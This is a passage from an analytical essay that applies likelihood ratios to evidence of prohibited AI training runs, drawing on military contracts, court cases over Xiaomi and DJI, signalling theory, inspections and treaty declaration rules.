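The violators are equally secretive in both rows. An analyst who trained when laboratories published freely and still interprets silence as Flyorov did would overestimate its weight as evidence by a factor of 12.

### Military customers

Defence work has also become more common among AI developers. In 2018, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of its employees protested. In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Early in 2026, Anthropic, already a military supplier, clashed publicly with the Pentagon over which military tasks were acceptable. The company would not allow its models to be used for mass domestic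 surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

If the analyst uses those four companies as her reference class, *f* is 1 and she learns nothing from a defence contract. Adding two leading developers without such a contract lowers *f* to two-thirds and raises the ceiling to 1.5.

The Chinese figures come from *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study of how the People's Liberation Army (PLA) buys AI, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Military-civil fusion is Beijing's policy of getting the army and the state-owned defence conglomerates to work more closely with civilian organisations. CSET compiled 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards. The notices cover 2023 and 2024 and name 1,560 winning organisations, 338 of which won more than one award, according to Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering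 China's Army to Rival the US*.

China's government counts more than 6,200 AI companies in the country, according to a 2026 report by Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and security risks. Even if all of the 1,560 suppliers were among them, only a quarter of Chinese AI companies would have had a PLA contract, and the ceiling would be about 4. Since some suppliers are universities and state conglomerates, the true share is lower and the ceiling is higher. By the same reasoning, the ceiling for repeat contracts is at least 18.

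The comparison that makes a PLA contract look like better evidence than a Pentagon contract is unfair. The American figure covers a few of the largest developers, while most of the 6,200 Chinese companies could never afford a training run that broke a treaty. The analyst should count contracts only among the Chinese companies that could afford one. Published notices also leave out any contract the army kept secret, which makes *f* look too low.

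In either country, a military contract still has a ratio of only about 1 against permitted defence work.

Jingan Technology is a start-up in Hangzhou, founded in 2021. Within three years it had received 6 million yuan in research subsidies and 1.5 million in rent support, and a state-owned investment company had become a minority shareholder. The subsidies are very weak evidence of military work, because local governments across China have long supported home-grown firms with money, land and office space, as Drew Thompson, a former US defence official, told Kharon.

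Jingan's customers and products are much better evidence that it does defence work. It lists the PLA and the state-owned arms maker Norinco as clients, and it sells one system that tracks aircraft, ships and military installations and another for guarding bases. Few purely commercial companies would do that. But under a limit on training runs, defence work is legal unless the runs are too large, and Jingan's list of products doesn't show how large its runs are.

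The company also had a reason to exaggerate. A start-up that wants military customers may describe itself as more military than it is, so its publicity has a high false-alarm rate as a sign of military work. In March 2026, the company claimed to have intercepted communications from American B-2 bombers, but aviation enthusiasts had posted the same audio clip the day before.

### Xiaomi and DJI in court

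American courts have examined evidence of this kind in public. In January 2021, the Pentagon put the smartphone maker Xiaomi on a list of "Communist Chinese military companies", which would have barred Americans from owning its shares. Xiaomi sued. According to the judge's opinion in *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2021), the two-page memo behind the decision relied on two facts from Xiaomi's annual report. The company planned to invest heavily in 5G (fast mobile networks) and AI, which the Pentagon considered essential to modern military operations, and its founder, Lei Jun, had received a state award as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics".

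The judge answered the first point by saying that Xiaomi's main competitors were also putting 5G and AI into their phones, and that a company that didn't would soon have obsolete products. In the terms used here, *f* was close to 1. He worried that the Pentagon's reasoning could cover any Chinese company whose technology also had a military use, and even American technology companies with Chinese subsidiaries.

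More than 500 entrepreneurs had received the same award as Lei since 2004, including the leaders of an infant-formula company and a barley-wine producer, and the maker of a well-known chilli sauce. The Pentagon had linked the award to a ministry that helps manage military-civil fusion, but according to Xiaomi's evidence, a local district had nominated Lei and a committee from several ministries had chosen him.

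The award is an example of a rare sign with almost no diagnostic value. Five hundred winners are a tiny fraction of China's entrepreneurs, so *f* is very small and the ceiling is very high. But if the award recognises business success, founders with military ties are no more likely to win it than equally successful founders without them, and the ratio is about 1.

The government's lawyers argued that the two facts were adequate when taken together and in light of China's policy of military-civil fusion. But if the facts are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of 1, their combined ratio is also 1, so combining them does not help. In his executive order on these investments, Donald Trump asserted that the policy compels civilian companies to support the military. If so, it applies to the chilli-sauce maker as well as to Xiaomi. It might therefore justify higher prior odds for all Chinese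 companies, but it does not help to tell them apart.

The judge called the evidence "paltry" and suspended the restrictions in March 2021. In May, the two sides submitted a proposed order in *Xiaomi Corporation v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2021) to cancel the designation. The outcome does not show that Xiaomi had no military ties. The judge also held that a company is "affiliated" with the army only through effective control or common ownership. Closer cooperation than the Pentagon had shown might still not have met that test.

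The drone maker DJI did worse with a similar argument under a newer law. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court considered whether DJI was knowingly receiving state assistance through the Chinese military's industrial planning system. The Pentagon's public evidence was that a planning agency with links to the military had recognised DJI as a National Enterprise Technology Center, one of 1,636. The status brings tax breaks and subsidies. The court accepted the evidence in August 2026.

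The status is common, but the court was right that it was relevant to the question before it, because a company with a status that brings subsidies is much more likely to be receiving them than a company without it. The same status would be very weak evidence of prohibited AI work. If ten of the 1,636 centres were doing such work, an analyst who knew only that a company was on the list would put the probability at 0.6%.

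DJI also said that Nokia Bell, Volkswagen and Nissan had the same status and made products with military applications. The court replied that the Pentagon did not have to investigate every similar company before listing one. That may be sensible law, but an analyst needs to compare similar companies to estimate *f*.

The court also applied a lenient standard, asking only whether a reasonable mind might accept the evidence as adequate. Evidence can meet that standard with a modest likelihood ratio. The Pentagon had separately found that DJI "contributes" to China's defence industry, but it blacked out its entire explanation for that finding in the public record. The court sent that question back to the lower court, which may look at the classified version.

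The Pentagon's report on DJI relied on an older version of the law. Amendments that Congress passed in 2024 count some state honours directly, so a company can qualify as a contributor to military-civil fusion because the Chinese government has named it a "Single Champion". An assessor applying that rule has to prove only that the company holds the title, which is no better evidence of military work than it was before. Similarly, the width of Iraq's aluminium tubes could prove a breach of the import rules without showing that the tubes were for centrifuges.

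### The same signs in two countries

Most of these signs have close equivalents in both the United States and China. Louisiana gave Applied Digital's project a sales-tax break, and Hangzhou subsidised Jingan. One of Jingan's vice presidents used to be an officer in the PLA's rocket force, and in 2024 OpenAI appointed a former NSA director, a retired general, to its board. Gupta and colleagues note that the US Defense Department funds much of America's advanced academic research on AI. In China, civilian programmes fund many academic AI projects, and analysts believe that some of that money comes from the PLA.

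An analyst can check her judgement by swapping the countries. If a tax break seems innocent in Louisiana but suspicious in Hangzhou, she should be able to explain why. A difference in *f* would be one good reason, though its effect can be counterintuitive. State shareholdings are common among Chinese technology companies and unusual among American ones, so a government stake is weaker evidence of something out of the ordinary in China than in the United States.

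She may also think that one government is more likely to break the agreement. That belief belongs in the prior odds, where readers can see it and dispute it. If she also raises the likelihood ratio for every sign of Chinese AI activity because she distrusts the Chinese government, she counts the same suspicion again with each new sign.

### A military headquarters as a hiding place

In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster argues that a military complex in south-west Beijing could conceal a data-centre campus for developing AGI. Webster is a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council but was writing in a personal capacity. Citing the Financial Times, he says the complex covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and has heavy security and signs of underground construction. He adds that it has room to expand, and that a nearby lake could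 cool the computers and partly mask their heat.

Webster accepts that the site is probably a hardened command centre, so the comparison is between a headquarters alone and a headquarters with a hidden AI campus. Both hypotheses include the headquarters, so evidence that it would explain by itself, such as the guards, the tunnels and most of the site's size, has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

The lake might be weak evidence of a hidden cluster. Suppose that planners who wanted to hide a cluster would choose a lakeside site 60% of the time, and planners of an ordinary headquarters 30% of the time. These figures are guesses that favour Webster's theory. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which raises a 1% probability to about 2%.

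Most of the argument shows only that the complex would be a good hiding place, not that anyone is using it as one. If China had fifty guarded military sites that could hold such a campus, and exactly one of them did, an analyst with no other information would give this site a 2% chance. An analyst in Beijing could make a similar case against the NSA's data centre in Utah, which is also secretive and well guarded and, unlike this complex, is known to contain many computers.

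A headquarters would need far less electricity than the computing Webster has in mind, which involves hundreds of thousands or even millions of AI chips. Half a million H100s would draw about 500 megawatts. New high-voltage lines, large substations or cooling plant on that scale would be hard to explain as part of an office complex or a bunker, so they could have a high ratio even against a permitted military headquarters. Based on what he calls a preliminary, non-specialist review, Webster writes that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site. He rightly adds that a government with a covert programme would try to hide the evidence. This makes the lack of evidence count less against his theory, but it does not support the theory.

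### A dataset of warships

Even when work clearly has a military subject, an analyst may not be able to tell who did it. In August 2023, Gupta and colleagues found a Chinese dataset called *Zhousidun* ("Zeus's Shield") on a public website for sharing training data. It contains 608 images of American and allied warships, mostly destroyers, with boxes drawn around their radars and missile launchers. The username suggested a link to ShanghaiTech University, but the researchers could not tell whether the dataset's creator was an academic testing ship-detection tools, a navy computer scientist, or an undergraduate hoping to impress defence employers.

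The labels are unusual. Gupta and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on ship detection and related work, and report that almost all modern methods detect whole ships rather than parts. Even if none of the 76 had labelled individual components, a sample of that size would support a ratio of at most about 26. The papers are also an imperfect reference class, because they would not include a student's private project.

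Other features suggest an amateur or an academic. The author took the images from news sites, military websites and Google Earth, and put the result where anyone could download it. As an invented example, suppose that 50% of navy projects of this kind would label components, compared with 4% of university ones. Suppose also that 2% of navy projects would end up on a public website under a university's name, compared with 50% of university ones. The labels would then be 12.5 times as likely if the project was the navy's, and the upload 25 times as likely if it was a university's. If the two are independent, together they favour a university by 2 to 1. Gupta and colleagues think the publication was probably an accident, which would make a navy origin more plausible than these figures suggest.

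To test the dataset, the researchers trained a standard detection model on it. The model did well on the dataset's own test images but found only about a quarter of the radars and launchers in computer-generated views of a destroyer. The researchers concluded that no military was likely to use such a model. But a navy's early experiments might be just as bad, so poor performance does not show who did the work.

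How much the author's identity matters depends on the rule. If a treaty banned armed forces from developing AI for targeting, an assessor would have to show that the author was working for the navy. If it banned everyone from building such a system, the labels would matter far more than the username.

### When these signs carry more weight

To distinguish prohibited work from permitted defence work, an analyst needs to know what a contract asks for. Suppose that 40% of prohibited military projects, but only 2% of permitted ones, have a contract to train a very large new model on chips with no outside connection. Finding such a contract has a ratio of 20 in favour of prohibited work over permitted defence work, whereas the existence of a contract alone had a ratio of 1. A contract to translate documents with an existing model should slightly lower the odds of a violation, because it requires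 no large training run.

Secrecy becomes more informative when it goes beyond what a business would want. Applied Digital signed its first NDAs for the Louisiana campus in December 2024, and the state announced the project in May 2026. A commercial operator usually has to go public at some point, because it needs customers, lenders and staff. A large site that is still anonymous after years of operation is harder to explain commercially, and so is one whose owner hides its purpose from its own auditors. Permitted defence sites may stay secret for decades, though, so long secrecy mainly counts against the commercial explanations. (Hiding something that a treaty obliges the operator to declare is far more serious.)

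A sudden change in an organisation's behaviour can also be informative, because the analyst can compare the organisation with its own past. She can infer little from secrecy at a laboratory that has always been secretive. But if a laboratory that used to publish its training methods stops within a few months, she can at least rule out habit as the explanation.

She still needs to know how often innocent organisations change as abruptly. According to Stanford HAI, Meta's transparency score fell from 60 to 31 between 2024 and 2025. The average score fell by 18 points over the same period, partly because the criteria had changed. Meta's fall was therefore only 11 points larger than the average, which makes it weaker evidence of a new secret programme than it might suggest on its own. The fall would deserve more attention if other companies, scored on the same criteria, had stayed as open as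 before. Even then, she would have to consider whether a new business strategy, a theft of trade secrets or a change of management explained it before giving it much weight.

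## Allowing for concealment, imitation and missing evidence

The ratios so far depend on a violator behaving the same way whether or not anyone is watching. But a violator who knows which signs an analyst counts can suppress them, or copy the signs of innocent work. Either response changes how often a sign appears when the work is prohibited, and therefore changes the likelihood ratio.

Suppose that 95% of civilian sites have paying customers and only 5% of prohibited sites do. A lack of customers is then 19 times as likely at a prohibited site as at a civilian one (0.95 ÷ 0.05). Once violators learn that inspectors look for customers, they take some on, until 80% of prohibited sites have them. A lack of customers is now only 4 times as likely at a prohibited site (0.20 ÷ 0.05). Having customers, which used to divide the odds of prohibited work by 19, now lowers them by only about 16%.

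Civilian operators also change their behavior when they learn which signs inspectors look for. Suppose that a sign appears at 40% of prohibited sites and 10% of civilian ones, and inspectors announce that they will visit every site that shows it. Civilian operators who can easily do without it drop it, until only 2% of them still show it. If violators need it for their work and 40% still show it, the ratio between the two rates rises from 4 to 20. If violators can drop it just as easily, and only 2% of them still show it, the ratio falls to 1. Publicity can therefore strengthen a sign or make it useless, depending on how easily each side can drop it.

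An analyst needs some signs that remain useful even when everyone knows about them. She could try to keep her list secret, but a government that accuses another in public usually has to show what it saw, and the next violator will learn from that.

### Signals and indices

The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). As Snyder explains in *Robert Jervis* (2000), a signal is an easily given indication of what an actor intends, while an index is evidence of how the actor will behave that is either too hard to fake or inherent in what the actor is. A navy's assurance that its new ship is a freighter is a signal, whereas the ship's hull is closer to an index. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), point out that a metal warship could once pass for a merchant vessel, but only after substantial modifications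 that made it a worse warship.

The economist Michael Spence worked out when a sign that people can choose to display will still separate one kind of person from another. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, borrows Jervis's terms but uses "signal" for anything a person can alter, even at great cost, and "index" for what nobody can alter, such as age. (Here the words keep Jervis's meanings.)

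His example has two groups of workers. Members of one group are worth 1 to an employer and members of the other are worth 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart before hiring. A given amount of education costs the less productive workers twice as much, counting effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has the required education and 1 to everyone else, so meeting the requirement raises any worker's pay by 1.

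| Education required | Cost to less productive workers | Cost to more productive workers | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Both groups |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | Only the more productive |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | Neither group |

Education separates the groups only if the requirement lies between 1 and 2. It doesn't make anyone more productive in this example, but it separates the groups because meeting the requirement would cost the less productive workers more than the 1 they would gain.

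The same condition applies to a sign of innocent AI work. The burden of faking the sign must outweigh what a violator gains by being believed, but showing it must still be worthwhile for an innocent operator. Everyone will show a sign that is easy to fake. If a sign is too burdensome even for innocent operators, nobody will show it, so its absence isn't evidence either way. Since some violators have more to gain than others, a few may fake even a burdensome sign, which makes the likelihood ratio informative but not decisive.

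Spence adds that a sign may separate people for some jobs but not others, because how hard it is to acquire may depend on one ability and not another. Similarly, letting inspectors count the chips in a hall would be very risky for an operator that is hiding chips to evade a cap, but would carry almost no risk for one that registered every chip and is using them for an illegally large training run.

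The analogy is limited because Spence's employer learns how productive workers are after hiring them and corrects any mistaken beliefs about education, whereas an analyst seldom learns whether a site she cleared was innocent. She could therefore keep using a mistaken ratio for years.

### Statements, policies, visits and inspections

A public promise to obey an agreement is easy to make. According to CSET, a pledge becomes credible when breaking it would do political, reputational or financial harm to the person who made it. But a violator suffers that harm only if someone finds out. Suppose a company gains $100 million from being believed and exposure would cost it $1 billion. On average, it would lose money by making a false promise only if the chance of exposure were above 10%. When monitoring is poor, a promise is therefore weak evidence of compliance, even if the penalty for breaking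 it is severe.

A statement can be informative even when the speaker seems to lose nothing by making it. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* describes a private, noncommittal message from imperial Germany that made Russia think Germany was more willing to fight for Austria. Most theories imply that the message should have had no effect, because German leaders had not publicly staked their reputation or made any explicit sacrifice. But Germany may have lost some Russian goodwill by sending it, since Russia perhaps expected less German support afterwards. An operator that announces that its site is lawful takes no comparable risk.

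Published safety policies are also easy to imitate. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) examines how difficult it is to send a signal without performing the corresponding action, and how the signal's meaning shifts under perverse incentives. A company can write a safety policy in a few weeks without intending to follow it. If customers and regulators favour companies that have one, violators will publish policies too, and the ratio will approach 1. A policy that gives outside auditors access to training records, and lets them publish what they find, would be much riskier for a violator. The analyst should give most weight to commitments that would hurt a violator and ignore the document's general tone.

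An open visit has a similar limitation if the host chooses the building and the day. A violator with several sites loses nothing by showing visitors a lawful one, so the visit is hardly evidence about the organisation as a whole. It is better evidence about the hall the visitors saw, but still weak under a limit on training runs, because they could see the chips but not what the chips were computing.

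Accepting an inspection can be much stronger evidence. *Signaling Games* (2007) defines a "verifiable information game" as one in which each type of player has a signal that only that type can send. Accepting an inspection comes close to this if the inspection would almost certainly expose a violation. Suppose that 60% of compliant operators would accept a thorough inspection, compared with 10% of violators. The ratio is then 0.17, so acceptance is good evidence of compliance. If the inspection were superficial, half of violators might take the risk, and the ratio would be 0.83. Passing the inspection is separate evidence, which the analyst should weigh after accounting for acceptance.

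Refusal is often weaker evidence than it looks. In the thorough case, 90% of violators refuse, but so do 40% of compliant operators, so a violator is only 2.25 times as likely to refuse. Vaynman and Volpe explain that a compliant state might refuse because, when armed forces and industry both use a technology widely, inspectors may learn about military weaknesses and trade secrets unrelated to the agreement. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* likewise warns of tensions between transparency, privacy and security. Armies and many industries use AI chips, so this problem is likely to be serious for AI.

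A treaty could make refusal much more informative by requiring all operators to accept inspections and by protecting their secrets. If only 2% of compliant operators then refused, compared with 40% of violators, the likelihood ratio for a refusal would be 20. Acceptance would become weaker evidence of compliance, since nearly every compliant operator and most violators would accept.

### Volpe's account of dual-use deception

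How hard it is to imitate innocent work depends partly on the technology. Tristan Volpe, a political scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, gave an account of this in 2019, writing about nuclear programmes that had begun to make parts with 3D printers. Vaynman and Volpe credit that work as the origin of their concept of distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use.

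He begins with the security dilemma, in which a state that arms or builds up its industry for its own safety alarms its rivals, who respond in kind. In his account, a new technology worsens this dilemma only if it makes producing nuclear weapons easier, faster or more secret. If it does, the severity of the dilemma depends on distinguishability.

If nobody can tell civilian work from military work, a peaceful government can reassure others only by giving up the technology, which it may be afraid to do because a rival could arm in secret. If a weapons programme cannot copy the pattern of peaceful work without defeating its own purpose, peaceful governments can build openly without causing alarm. Between these extremes, a government with a weapons programme can plausibly deny it, and a peaceful government struggles to prove that it doesn't have one.

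Volpe thinks 3D printing could make legitimate and illicit production either harder or easier to tell apart. In a conventional factory, moulds and special tools help reveal what the factory makes, whereas one printer can make many different parts from digital files. In his example, an inspector finds a file for printing a plutonium sphere, and the company says it belongs to an experiment unrelated to weapons. But manufacturers already build sensors into their printers, and the data could show what legitimate production normally looks like, so that illicit production would stand out.

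He also describes how a government can show that its motives are peaceful while it continues to invest. It can limit its capacity to make weapons, accept intrusive monitoring, or ask third parties to guarantee its commitments. It can also make its programme a kind of hostage by depending on foreign suppliers or leaving itself open to attack. These measures satisfy Spence's condition if they are much more burdensome for a government that plans to cheat than for one that doesn't. They also need to survive later political changes, since a state may accept limits while it is weak and reject them once it is strong.

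Some of these measures would suit AI better than others. If a government let inspectors confirm that it owned only 10,000 H100 chips, that would be strong evidence that it was not approaching a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. It would be almost no evidence about a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which those chips could reach within days. Dependence on foreign suppliers restrains a government less in AI than in nuclear power, because a reactor eventually needs new fuel, while chips keep working after deliveries stop.

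Volpe did not test his predictions about 3D printing, partly because little public data existed. Vaynman and Volpe later examined arms control across 24 military technologies. When a technology was widely used and its military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart, as with drones and cyber weapons, states almost never reached an agreement. Nuclear technology's uses are also hard to tell apart, but the technology is kept largely separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so states could tolerate intensive inspections.

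They judge distinguishability by a technology's physical features, how it is developed, where and how states deploy it, and how quickly a user can convert it from civilian to military use. Permitted and prohibited AI training appear hard to tell apart on all four criteria, because both can use the same chips, methods and buildings, and an operator can switch between them by changing the software. Their data cover whether states reached agreements, not whether analysts judged sites correctly, so they support any particular likelihood ratio only indirectly. But their reasoning suggests that outward signs of AI work will be easy to imitate.

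### What an empty search is worth

The value of finding nothing depends on how good the search was. Let *d* be the search's detection rate for violations, and let *f* now stand for its false-alarm rate at civilian sites. Then:

likelihood ratio for a find = *d* ÷ *f*

likelihood ratio for an empty search = (1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *f*)

The next table uses a false-alarm rate of 1% and a prior probability of 10%. The search finds 90% of violators who do not conceal their work and 20% of those who do. If half of all violators conceal their work, the average detection rate is 55%.

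| Violators who conceal | Detection rate | Ratio for a find | Probability after a find | Ratio for an empty search | Probability after an empty search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90 | 91% | 0.10 | 1.1% |
| Half | 55% | 55 | 86% | 0.45 | 4.8% |
| All | 20% | 20 | 69% | 0.81 | 8.2% |

Concealment weakens evidence of compliance more than it weakens evidence of a violation. When half of violators conceal, an empty search loses about two-thirds of its weight, falling from 10 decibans to 3.4. A find loses only about 2 of its 20 decibans, so it is still strong evidence.

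A second empty search is weaker evidence than the first. After one empty search, eight in nine of the remaining violators are concealers, because the search has already caught most of the others. If a second search of the same kind also finds nothing, and its result is independent of the first for each type of site, it has a ratio of 0.73. The two searches together have a ratio of 0.33, rather than the 0.21 an analyst would get by squaring 0.45. If concealers set off the search no more often than innocent sites do, no number of empty searches could bring the ratio below 0.5, and she would need a different kind of search.

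The detection rate should describe the kind of violator the analyst is worried about. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller facilities employ fewer people and have a lower public profile, so they leave fewer traces for informants and document searches as well as for satellites. If a search for violators did only as well as Epoch AI's catalogue, which covers 15% of frontier chips, an empty result would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.86. The detection rate for a small hidden site would probably be lower still. A rate measured on operators who were not trying to hide is likely to overstate the chance of detecting those who are.

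The same analysis applies when an operator accepts an inspection and passes it. The operator can truthfully announce that it passed whether the inspection was thorough or superficial, but the strength of the evidence differs. If a thorough inspection finds 90% of violations, the combined ratio for accepting and passing it is 0.17 × 0.10, or about 0.017. For a superficial inspection that finds 20%, the combined ratio is 0.83 × 0.81, or about 0.67.

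### The claim that silence shows good concealment

A search may find nothing because the site is innocent or, as someone who already suspects a violation may point out, because a skilful violator hid the evidence. Counting sites shows which explanation an empty search makes more likely. Of the 2,000 sites below, 200 are prohibited, and half of those conceal their work.

| Kind of site | Number | Search finds something | Search finds nothing |
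|---|---|---|---|
| Violator, not concealing | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Violator, concealing | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Civilian | 1,800 | 18 | 1,782 |

Before the search, a site had a 5% chance of being a concealed violation. After an empty search, the chance is 80 in 1,872, or 4.3%, so even a well-hidden violation has become less likely. Among sites where the search found nothing, eight-ninths of violators are concealing their work, up from one-half of violators before the search. The suspicious analyst correctly infers that any violation is now more likely to be a concealed one, but mistakes this for a higher chance of a violation.

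Silence favours the prohibited hypothesis only when the detection rate, *d*, is lower than the false-alarm rate, *f*, meaning that civilian sites are more likely than prohibited ones to leave the trace she failed to find. Even a perfect concealer, with a detection rate of zero, can raise the ratio for silence only to 1 ÷ (1 − *f*), which is 1.01 when the false-alarm rate is 1%. For silence to double the odds of prohibited work, civilian sites would have to leave the trace at least half the time.

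Traces of ordinary business can meet this condition. Most civilian sites have customers, so a site without any is suspicious. Physicists normally published their work, so Flyorov could infer something from missing papers. An analyst who treats missing evidence as a bad sign should therefore name the trace that an innocent operator would have left and estimate how often innocent operators leave it, because otherwise the missing evidence is at best neutral.

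The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is strictly true only when *d* equals *f*, and such a search is uninformative whatever its result. Detected concealment, by contrast, is a positive finding, and its likelihood ratio depends on how often innocent operators conceal the same thing for their own reasons.

Some analysts go further and treat a sign as evidence of guilt whether it is present or absent. They take a plan for an illegal training run as proof of a violation, and the lack of one as proof that the violators are disciplined. This is contradictory because, under each hypothesis, the probabilities of finding the plan and not finding it add up to 1. If inspectors are more likely to find the plan when the work is prohibited, they must be less likely to find nothing when the work is prohibited, so the likelihood ratios for the two outcomes cannot both favor prohibited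 work.

The site counts show the same thing. The search finds something at 128 sites, where the probability of prohibited work rises to 86%, and nothing at the other 1,872, where it falls to 4.8%. Weighted by the number of sites, these probabilities average out to the original 10%. If an analyst knows she will be more suspicious whatever the search finds, she should already be more suspicious, and she has no reason to run the search.

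An inspector can consistently treat two opposite results as suspicious if she treats a third as reassuring. Suppose she asks for a site's operating records. Among civilian operators, 10% have none, 85% have ordinary records with a few mistakes, and 5% have flawless ones. Among violators, the figures are 30%, 50% and 20%. Violators are then 3 times as likely as civilian operators to have no records and 4 times as likely to have flawless ones, but only 0.59 times as likely to have ordinary ones, so she has to count ordinary records in the operator's favour.

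## Seeking evidence that tells the hypotheses apart

An inspector can choose what evidence to collect, such as operating records, and some evidence can change the odds much more than the rest. She can often tell which evidence will do this before collecting it, by writing down what each hypothesis predicts and looking for where the predictions differ.

Suppose a rule bans training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the site in question is a hall with 10,000 H100 chips.

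| Observation | Serving customers | Permitted training | Prohibited training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A steady demand of about 10 megawatts | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Power that rises and falls in a regular cycle, about once a second | Unusual | Expected | Expected |
| One model in training on every chip for 40 days | Ruled out | Ruled out | Plausible |

The steady demand doesn't help tell the hypotheses apart, because all of them predict it. The regular cycle distinguishes training from serving customers, but it doesn't show whether the training is permitted. Running all the chips for forty days at half their rated speed would come to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Evidence of that run would bear directly on the accusation, but it is the hardest of the three kinds of evidence to get.

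### Judging a test before running it

Forensic scientists have a procedure for this, called case pre-assessment. Roger Cook, Ian Evett and colleagues at Britain's Forensic Science Service set it out in 1998 in *A Model for Case Assessment and Interpretation*. Before examining anything, the scientist writes down the prosecution's account and the defence's account, lists the results an examination might produce, and estimates how probable each result is under each account. She then decides whether the examination is worth doing.

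Suppose a man is accused of smashing a window. If police seize his jumper within the hour, the laboratory will probably find glass on it if he is guilty and probably won't if he is innocent. If they seize it a week later, most of any glass will have fallen off, and the laboratory should expect to find nothing either way. The examination would cost the same but would hardly be worth doing. Estimating these probabilities in advance helps police decide whether to examine the jumper, and it stops the scientist from adjusting them to suit the result.

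An analyst of AI sites can do the same. In the next table, the chances of finding a written order to hide a training run come from the first section's example, and the other figures are also invented. Average weight is how far, in decibans, each option should move the odds towards the truth if the probability of prohibited work is 10% at the start. (Good called this the expected weight of evidence.)

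| Option | Chance of a positive result: prohibited / civilian | Ratio if positive | Ratio if negative | Average weight | Days of work | Weight per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another satellite image | 90% / 85% | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Search of staff messages for an order to hide a run | 25% / 0.5% | 50 | 0.75 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Power monitor on the hall | 90% / 5% | 18 | 0.11 | 8.8 | 10 | 0.9 |

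The message search moves the odds an average of 1.4 decibans in the right direction. If the site is prohibited, the search has a 25% chance of adding 17 decibans and a 75% chance of subtracting 1.2, for an average gain of 3.3. If the site is civilian, the search almost always finds nothing, and it moves the odds an average of 1.1 decibans in the right direction. The overall average gives the prohibited case a weight of 10% and the civilian case a weight of 90%.

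A written order is much stronger evidence than an alarm from the power monitor, with a ratio of 50 against 18. But trying the monitor is worth over six times as much as searching for an order, because the search has only about a 3% chance of finding one, and finding nothing means little. The search still comes first in this example because it takes a single day. If it finds nothing, the analyst goes on to the monitor.

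Average weight is only a rough guide, because the best evidence to seek also depends on the decision the analyst has to make. If she needs a ratio of at least 9 to justify an inspection, as in the earlier example, no satellite image here could provide it. Even a free image would then be useless to her unless a negative result could change what she does.

Collecting one kind of evidence can also spoil another. Once she interviews the staff, the operator knows that someone is suspicious and can remove evidence before the monitor arrives. She should usually start with evidence that the operator can't alter or won't notice her collecting.

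### What a duty to declare changes

A treaty can also create diagnostic evidence, as with the unregistered chips discussed earlier. An unannounced site is very weak evidence while owners have no duty to declare it, but it becomes stronger evidence once a treaty requires them to.

Suppose a treaty requires owners to declare every site above a certain size. As an illustration, assume that 80% of prohibited sites and 2% of permitted ones go undeclared. The likelihood ratio for an undeclared site is then 40, which would raise a 10% probability of prohibited work to 82%. The ratio is high because the treaty gives honest owners a reason to behave differently from violators, even though the buildings and chips are the same as before.

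The ratio depends heavily on how well honest owners comply. If 10% of permitted sites went undeclared because the forms were confusing or the threshold was unclear, the ratio would fall to 8 and the probability to 47%. Simple forms and a clear threshold therefore make a missing declaration much stronger evidence of prohibited work, even though they don't directly catch violators.

Some owners will still make honest mistakes. A company may miscount its chips after a merger, or miss a deadline. The analyst can separate many of these cases from violations by asking the owner to explain. Suppose that 90% of the honest owners who failed to declare put it right within a month of being asked, but only 30% of violators do. Sites that stay undeclared then make up 56% of prohibited sites and 0.2% of permitted ones, a ratio of 280. Sites that their owners declare late have a ratio of about 13, so a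 late declaration is still suspicious, but much less so than continued silence. (To support a rate as low as 0.2%, she would have to check about 1,500 permitted sites and find no example.)

Baker and colleagues list a request for clarification as the mildest response to an ambiguous finding. The stronger responses are focused investigations, narrow use of more intrusive checks, temporary pauses of the chips, and partial penalties. Asking first is a useful way to gather evidence because honest owners and violators are likely to answer differently.

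Baker and colleagues note that when a party refuses to cooperate, an agreement could presume that it has committed a substantive violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and could also treat the refusal as a procedural violation in its own right. Refusing an inspection is enough to prove the procedural violation, but presuming a substantive one is riskier because some compliant operators also refuse. Under the earlier figures for a treaty with mandatory inspections, 40% of violators and 2% of compliant operators refuse. Among 2,000 sites, of which 200 are prohibited, 80 violators and 36 compliant operators would refuse. The presumption would wrongly condemn those 36, or 31% of all who refused.

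A government might accept that error rate, partly because the threat of the presumption would persuade more innocent operators to allow access. But the presumption only determines who has to prove what. It doesn't change the evidence, so an assessment should still give the odds.

### Detecting training from outside the chips

The regular cycle in the opening table comes from the way large models train. In each step, which takes about a second, thousands of chips compute at high power and then draw about 30% less while they exchange results. When a data centre answers customers' requests instead, requests arrive and finish continuously, so its power demand fluctuates without a fixed rhythm.

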